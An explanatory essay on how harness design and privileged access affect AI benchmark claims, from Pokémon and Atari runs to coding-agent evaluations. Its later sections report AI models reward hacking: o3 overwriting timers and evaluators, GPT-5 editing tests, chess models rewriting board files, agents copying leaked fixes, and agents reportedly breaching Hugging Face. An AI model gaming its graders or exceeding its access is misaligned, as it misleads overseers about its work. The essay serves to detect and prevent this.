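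The best-documented run of 2025 began on 28 March, when Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue, in the spirit of Anthropic's earlier Claude Plays Pokémon. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, Zhang modified the harness as difficulties arose. Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours. A second run, with the harness held constant, began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours.

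Google discloses the changes and labels the earlier run as the development run, which is good practice. During that run, Zhang watched for places where the model got stuck and adjusted the software in response, so the achievement was partly Zhang's. The second run is better evidence of what the model and harness could do without such repairs. It doesn't show how well they would handle an unfamiliar game, because Zhang had developed the harness on this one. The halved time doesn't by itself measure the value of the finished harness, because the second run also used a newer version of the model.

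*VISTA* (He, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed. It tested Claude Opus 5.0 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which are interactive puzzles scored by how efficiently the player acts compared with people. A new harness raised the model's score from 40.68 to a perfect 100, and the model used 57.4% fewer actions than people needed on their first try.

VISTA keeps every past image in its original form and lets the model retrieve and rearrange them. This helps a great deal, but it only stores and organizes what the model has already seen. A harness can therefore more than double a score without revealing any hidden state. For a Pokémon result, "used a harness" is too vague, because the harness may have supplied facts from the game's memory, a better way to organize past observations, or both.

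### Separating the model from the harness

Benchmark designers have started to include this distinction in their rules. *MedicalHarness* runs the same models in different harnesses, holding the tasks, time limits and other conditions fixed, and then divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and chance. The interaction matters because a harness that greatly improves one model's scores may not help another model.

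*Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, records the harness and the type of observation with every submission. Its two built-in harnesses show the model only the current observation. One prompts the model for an action immediately, and the other prompts it for brief reasoning first. Since the information is identical, any difference in their results is due to the prompting.

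*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) instead gives every agent the same access. In its track for short tasks, agents receive only screen frames and act only by pressing Game Boy buttons, with no special harness. The track has 500 tasks across ten games from five series, including Pokémon. Each series has one game for practice and another that appears only in the test. Agents may practice for as long as they like but get no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. These rules would exclude a harness that decodes memory, and the separate test games make it harder to tune an agent to one title.

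*SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) reports the latest results on Pokémon Blue. It counts the game frames an agent needs to reach each milestone. The times below assume 60 frames a second.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time | Multiple of the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
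| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled early in the game. If the benchmark had recorded only whether a model earned the badge, the three successful models would have tied, even though one took three times as long as another. These figures cannot be compared with Gemini's 813 hours, which were streaming time for the whole game.

*SpeedrunBench* also separates two kinds of attempt. In online play, the model starts the game and plays it. In offline play, it begins with the recording of Opus 5's run and has 200 iterations to find a faster route. Offline play resembles improving a demonstration on Montezuma's Revenge, and a record there would be a different achievement from a record in online play.

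### When memory reading changes a claim

Reading memory only during training doesn't affect a claim about how well the finished policy plays from the screen, but it does affect a claim about learning from pixels, because memory gave the agent information it would otherwise have had to extract from the images. Delfosse and colleagues suggest an approach of this kind, in which an agent learns to make decisions from decoded memory and later switches to a neural network that finds the objects in the picture. Its final score could be compared with other screen-based scores, but a comparison of training times would need a note about the memory access.

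Data from the game's memory can also enter training through the reward. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a bonus each time the room number in memory changes. The network's only input is the screen, but it is trained on information that the game score does not contain. An access statement that lists only the network's inputs would omit this.

Reading memory during the test changes the task, and how much depends on which facts the agent receives. With a list of visible objects, the agent no longer has to recognize them in the image, whereas a hidden timer or the position of an invisible enemy gives it information that a player who sees only the screen cannot have. Researchers can measure the effect by replacing the memory feed with a program that tries to extract the same facts from the screen, then running the same policy again. If the score stays the same, the agent did not need the privileged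 source. If it falls, either the loss of the hidden facts or the vision program's errors caused the drop, and a further test that removes only the hidden facts would separate the two.

Scoring is the only use of the game's memory common to all agents, because the Arcade Learning Environment calculates rewards from memory even for agents that see only pixels. This is harmless as long as the agent receives only its normal reward and cannot read the answers it is scored against or change the values used to calculate its score.

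## Language-model agents that reach the state used to grade them

An Atari agent can change its score only by playing, because the joystick is its only way to affect the console. A language model working on programming or office tasks can open files, install software and run commands, often on a machine that also holds the correct answers or the grader, the program that scores its work.

Some researchers deliberately let language models save and restore their work, and disclose that they do. In other cases, models have reached answers or graders that nobody meant them to use, and researchers discovered this only by examining the runs.

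### How a task is built

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the project's code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests to check that those that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still do. The model is not supposed to see the developers' own fix or its tests.

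The model works in a container, an isolated software environment with the project and its tools already installed. The harness runs the model's commands there and returns the output until the model submits its work.

Running the tests in the container where the agent worked is convenient because the right versions of all the software are already there. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, worked this way. The original grader restored the test files but not the installed programs, so the agent's other changes were still in place when the tests ran.

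The answers can end up in the container too. Most projects record their history with Git, which stores every saved version of the code. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that benchmark builders usually download a project's full history and then set the files back to a date before the fix. Unless they also delete everything after that date, the history still contains the fix.

In computer-use benchmarks, an agent's normal work changes, by design, the same state that determines its score. WebArena, for example, gives agents working copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and its grader inspects the web pages to determine whether the agent has completed the task.

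### Restoring text during training

The simplest state to save is text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained language models on math problems, rewarding a solution only if its final answer was correct. A solution may contain many steps, and the training algorithm has to determine which ones helped.

The state *s*ₜ is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. To return to it, the researchers feed that text back into the model. VinePPO does this at each step, lets the model finish the solution *K* times, and averages the rewards *R* of those continuations η:

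V(*s*ₜ) = (1/*K*) · [R(η₁) + … + R(η_*K*)]

A step's credit is the average success of continuations after it minus the average before it. If 2 of 10 continuations succeed before a step and 7 of 10 succeed after it, the step gets a credit of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate these values, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found its estimates barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

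VinePPO beat PPO on two sets of math problems and matched the competing methods' best accuracy up to three times as fast. All the methods trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO's extra continuations apparently do not count toward that total, so elapsed time is the fairer comparison.

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that resets to intermediate states are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning. With text, however, anyone who can run a model can give it half a solution to continue, so competing methods can use such resets too. At test time, the finished model works without resets, writing one solution per problem from the beginning. Kazemnejad and colleagues also disclose their use of saved states, and there is little reason to object to it.

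### Searching websites and code during the test

A web agent that can undo its mistakes has an advantage in the test. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) let an agent try several actions on a page, score the results and return to the most promising page. A language model produced the scores by looking at screenshots and estimating whether the agent was on course to finish the task.

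To return to a chosen page, the program reset the website and repeated the actions that had led there. The browser's back button was not enough because it could lose typed text or the scroll position. This is the web equivalent of replaying button presses, and it works because the benchmark's websites respond the same way each time.

Search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a version that relies more on images. The VisualWebArena score was a record. The results table gives scores with and without search in separate columns, so readers can see which agents could backtrack.

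Some of the gain comes from extra computation. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 32.0% with a small search and 37.0% with a larger one. When the agent instead made several complete attempts and the best was chosen, the success rate levelled off at about 30%. The small search used about as much computation as five complete attempts, so for the same amount of computation, backtracking may have helped the agent complete only a few more tasks.

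Koh and colleagues also tried replacing the language model's estimates with the benchmark's own reward, which raised the success rate to 43.5%. An agent with that signal can check its work against the grader before submitting it. They reported this result to show how much the success rate could improve with better estimates, and did not use it to claim the record.

The method does not carry over to live websites. An agent cannot reset a real shop, so any order it places while exploring stays placed. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking actions that cannot be undone, or limiting search to work such as programming and spreadsheets.

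*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system of the same name that does save and restore code. A model saves its progress at intervals, together with a short summary. It then reads all the summaries, picks a saved point and writes itself an instruction for what to do next. The harness restores the project's files and the text that led to that point. Old points remain available, much as cells do in Go-Explore's archive, but the model chooses which one to return to, whereas Go-Explore uses a formula.

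The researchers trained TreeFlex and a competing system, FoldAgent, from the same model. TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, while two versions of FoldAgent solved 43.3% and 45.2%. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, TreeFlex scored 48.8% and FoldAgent 42.8%. The research task has no files to restore, so that gain must come from how TreeFlex organizes its notes and search. The coding experiment compares whole systems, so it cannot show how much the file snapshots added.

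| Method | What it restores | During training | During the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Text | Yes | No |
| Tree search for web agents | A website, by reset and replay | No training | Yes |
| TreeFlex | Text and, for coding, the project's files | Yes | Yes |

TreeFlex's snapshots contain only work the model has already done, and programmers save and restore their own code every day. Using these snapshots is therefore compatible with a claim about fixing bugs, as long as the harness does not restore the hidden tests or let the model consult them between attempts.

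### Models that interfered with their graders

Undeclared access came to wide attention in 2025. Researchers say a model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the intended task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports on its tests of software and AI research skills.

OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which consists of harder research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, and it submitted code that interfered with the timing and returned a correct result the grader had already calculated. In other cases, its code replaced the evaluator, or the comparison between its output and the right answer, so that it always passed.

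RE-Bench let the model read the entire scoring program, which METR suggests may have given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring program.

The evidence that o3 could recognize the problem is stronger. After it had produced one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR tried instructions not to cheat on one task, with 20 runs for each wording, and they made almost no difference. METR knew of only one person paid to do its tasks who had cheated in a similar way, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

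METR found these cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model review the runs. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided the detection problem by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function might have to return 5 to pass a test when the instructions specified 4. The models could read and edit the tests but were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had broken the instructions.

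GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On smaller, single-file problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%. These figures measure how readily a model cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, not how much of GPT-5's normal SWE-bench score came from cheating.

Changes to the instructions and the available options had very uneven effects on the tasks with contradictory tests:

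| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, single-file tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

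Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though models could still write code that recognized a particular test. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the tests where possible, even when the prompt forbids cheating.

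A 2025 study by Palisade Research comes closest to the Atari dispute, because it involved a stored game. Reasoning models, including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1, had to play chess against the program Stockfish. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), these models edited the game state or other files in a substantial fraction of trials when losing. Two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried this only after a hint that normal play would not work.

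The position on a chessboard is part of the task and also determines who wins, so a model that rewrites the position changes both the task and the measure of its performance.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased exploitation, as did more reasoning effort. In most test environments, at least one model rarely exploited the task, so the tasks do not make exploitation unavoidable.

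Agents can also reach systems beyond the test machine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

### Fixes that came with the task

In 2025, users of SWE-bench discovered that its containers included later versions of the projects, with the fixes that models were supposed to write. The maintainers' code for removing these versions had left some behind. They corrected the error, but the same problem later turned up in SWE-Bench Pro.

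The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history.

Agents can also find the same answers on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit at Cursor, which makes programming software. A second model read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, with no indication of which had passed. Opus found the published fix online in 57% of the runs and took it from the project's history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, it retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

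Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again.

| Model and benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

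The restrictions changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but lower under the restrictions. Jain reports this result and says Cursor does not treat Composer's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable.

The scores fell much less than one might expect from the 63% figure. On SWE-Bench Pro, 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% success rate is about 55 percentage points, but blocking the internet lowered the score by only 14. As a rough estimate, the model could have solved about three quarters of the tasks behind those 55 points without the answer. The block may also have removed some legitimate help, such as documentation, in which case the share would be higher.

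Dan and colleagues found something similar when they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. A leading model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) without access to GitHub. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, but probably not many. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

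A model that copies an answer may still have been able to find it without copying, but nobody could tell from the original score whether it had that ability.

### The audits of 2026

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways an agent could score highly on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. The most damaging flaws were environments shared by the agent and the grader, and grading that relied on output the agent could influence.

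BenchJack's scores show what the benchmarks allowed an agent to do, but they don't measure how often models did it in ordinary runs. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They called a pass unearned if the model did not solve the intended task. To count it as a violation, they also required evidence showing how the model got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

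The table gives the violations on SWE-Bench Pro. Each task counts once, even if a model cheated on it in several runs.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Cheating rates rose sharply and then fell in the newest models. Little of the decline occurred because models that stopped cheating failed the task instead and dropped out of the comparison. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 (67%). A larger uncertainty is that access to project history and the internet varied between runs, so some of the changes may come from the test setup. Luo and colleagues therefore present the figures as descriptions of these runs, not as fixed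 properties of the models.

Gui tested whether models would look for an answer that was not there. The tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed the projects' later history, cut off the internet and made the files read-only. In three runs per task, nearly every model still searched for the fix. The models came from six developers but did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so the result does not contradict the decline that Luo and colleagues found.

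The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled, and they were most common on the hardest tasks. Gui does not count every look at the project's history as cheating, because reading it is ordinary engineering practice, and treats a fix the model remembers from training as honest. Gui puts searches outside the project, including queries about installed software, in the most serious category. A programmer might make some of those queries for innocent reasons, so the figures depend partly on how Gui interpreted them.

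Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes such environments. While training a model on programming tasks, its developers found that the model had earned rewards by taking fixes from project histories and copying finished code left elsewhere in the container. Reinforcement learning would strengthen that behavior, which makes Gui's explanation plausible, although the training data of most commercial models is not public.

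*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) hides a solution and tests in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and records when an agent opens them. This makes searches for grading material easier to count. Each recorded case is a real access, but the benchmark does not detect other kinds of cheating, so its rates are lower bounds on how often agents cheat.

### Four questions for comparing these cases with Go-Explore

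Four questions help distinguish these cases from one another and from Go-Explore: who opened the access, whether anyone disclosed it, whether it extended to the task itself or to the measure used for grading, and whether the final test ran without it.

| Case | Who opened the access? | Was it disclosed? | What did it reach? | Did the final test run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | Its researchers | Yes, although the first headline omitted the conditions | The task | Yes |
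| Pokémon agent that receives facts from the game's memory | The harness developer | Only if the developer describes the harness | The task | No |
| Coding agent that reads a future fix | The benchmark's builders, by mistake | Not with the score; auditors found it later | The answer behind the tests | No |
| Agent that alters its grader | The builders left the grader exposed, and the agent used the opening | Not with the score; reviewers found it later | The measure | No |

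Disclosure is harder when the agent finds the access itself. Uber's researchers knew that their program loaded saved states because they had written it to do so. A company that runs a coding agent can report the access it provided, but it may not know that the agent looked up the answers unless it audits the runs.

The distinction between the task and the measure is less clear when an agent reads a future fix. The tests are unchanged, and the submitted code may work. A user who only wants a repaired program might be satisfied, as a rescue team would be with a robot trained in a deterministic simulator. But the benchmark is supposed to predict how the model will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a copied fix provides almost no evidence of that.

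If a model reads leaked fixes only in training and then takes a sealed test, its score reflects what it can do without them. Go-Explore's final network is similar, since it is also tested without the privileged access used earlier in training. Training may still have taught the model to search for answers, but someone would have to read the logs of the sealed test to find out.

### For and against the analogy

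The case for the analogy is that readers of all four claims assume a narrower interface than the agent had. Readers of a Montezuma's Revenge record assumed that the agent had found its way by playing, and readers of a SWE-bench score assume that the model worked out the fix from the code. Readers of a Pokémon result assume that the model played by looking at the screen, and readers of any test score assume that the grader worked correctly. In each case, the score alone did not reveal the extra access that the software allowed.

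Removing the access and measuring again also helps in each case. Ecoffet and colleagues estimated how many more frames Go-Explore's search would need without restoring states, and Cursor reran its models without the project history. Both found that the access contributed a great deal to the result but did not account for all of it. This test is equally useful whether a person or a model decided to use the access.

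Go-Explore's saved states contained only what its own search had already reached, whereas a future fix is a complete solution written by somebody else. The closest equivalent on Atari is a human demonstration. Salimans and Chen's agent learned from one but had to play the test without it, while a coding agent that copies the fix is in effect using the demonstration during the test.

Altering the grader is even less like what Go-Explore did, because Go-Explore's final score counted points that the network had earned in the game. Once an agent has changed its grader, the score no longer depends on its work. The equivalent in an Atari game is editing the bytes in memory that hold the score to make it higher.

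The agent's role also differs, because Go-Explore carried out a search that its designers had written and described, while o3 cheated in METR's tests even when instructed not to. That is evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is checking, which was not at issue in the Atari dispute.

The comparison with Go-Explore therefore applies well to the Pokémon agent, whose developer chose the access and can describe it. It applies only partly to the agent that reads a fix. Both cases call for a rerun without the access, but Go-Explore had to find its own solution, while the agent read one. The comparison does not apply when the grader has been altered, because the score would not be meaningful even if the access were described accurately.

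### Keeping the grader out of reach

The most effective protection is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never had access to. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. While working, the agent can connect only to the language model, and the project history contains no fix.

Grading patches in a clean container caught several cases that the old setup would have missed. When some models could not download a component they needed, they made a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed in the original container but failed in the clean one. A fake inside the patch would be copied into the clean container too, so Dan and colleagues also examine the patches and logs. No such protection can remove a published fix that a model memorized in training.

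*Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats all code from the agent as potentially hostile. Its grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected results or write the reward. Because some official tests are public, the benchmark also uses altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. The developers attacked their own graders before release to find remaining weaknesses.

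Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and found that a patch could stop the recorded method of cheating but leave the same protected information available by another route. They therefore had agents attempt the repaired tasks again and judged any new passes by the original standard. Similarly, an agent barred from restoring Atari states can get around the ban by replaying button presses.

Some benchmark designs are much easier to repair than others. After three rounds of attack and repair, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit to below 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, one round of repairs stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack found others. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a new design if the agent and grader share an environment.

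Jain points out that some benchmarks are meant to measure how well an agent uses a project's history or the web, so broad access is part of the task. Jain advises designers to decide what the score should measure, build the harness around that and describe the setup with the result. The results for SWE-Bench Pro V2 list the model, its reasoning effort and its harness, and the accompanying protocol specifies network access separately for setup, the agent's work and grading.

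### What to do with a tainted score

When an auditor finds cheating in a run, someone has to decide how to count that run. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 pass honestly, 20 fail and 20 pass by cheating. The original score is 80%. Excluding the runs that involved cheating gives 60 out of 80, or 75%, while counting them as failures gives 60%. If a report says only that it "removed" cheating, readers cannot tell which method produced its score.

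METR excludes successful cheating attempts from the capability results it reports, but warns that it may miss some. Luo and colleagues publish the share of passes that were unearned, so readers can see how much of a score is in doubt. They do not consider a repaired task ready for reuse if nobody can pass it honestly.

The most informative option is to block the model's access to the fixes and run it again. The model had copied fixes for 351 tasks, and it passed 237 of them when rerun without GitHub. Counting all 351 as failures would have wrongly treated it as unable to solve those 237, while keeping the original score would have credited it with the 114 it did not pass.
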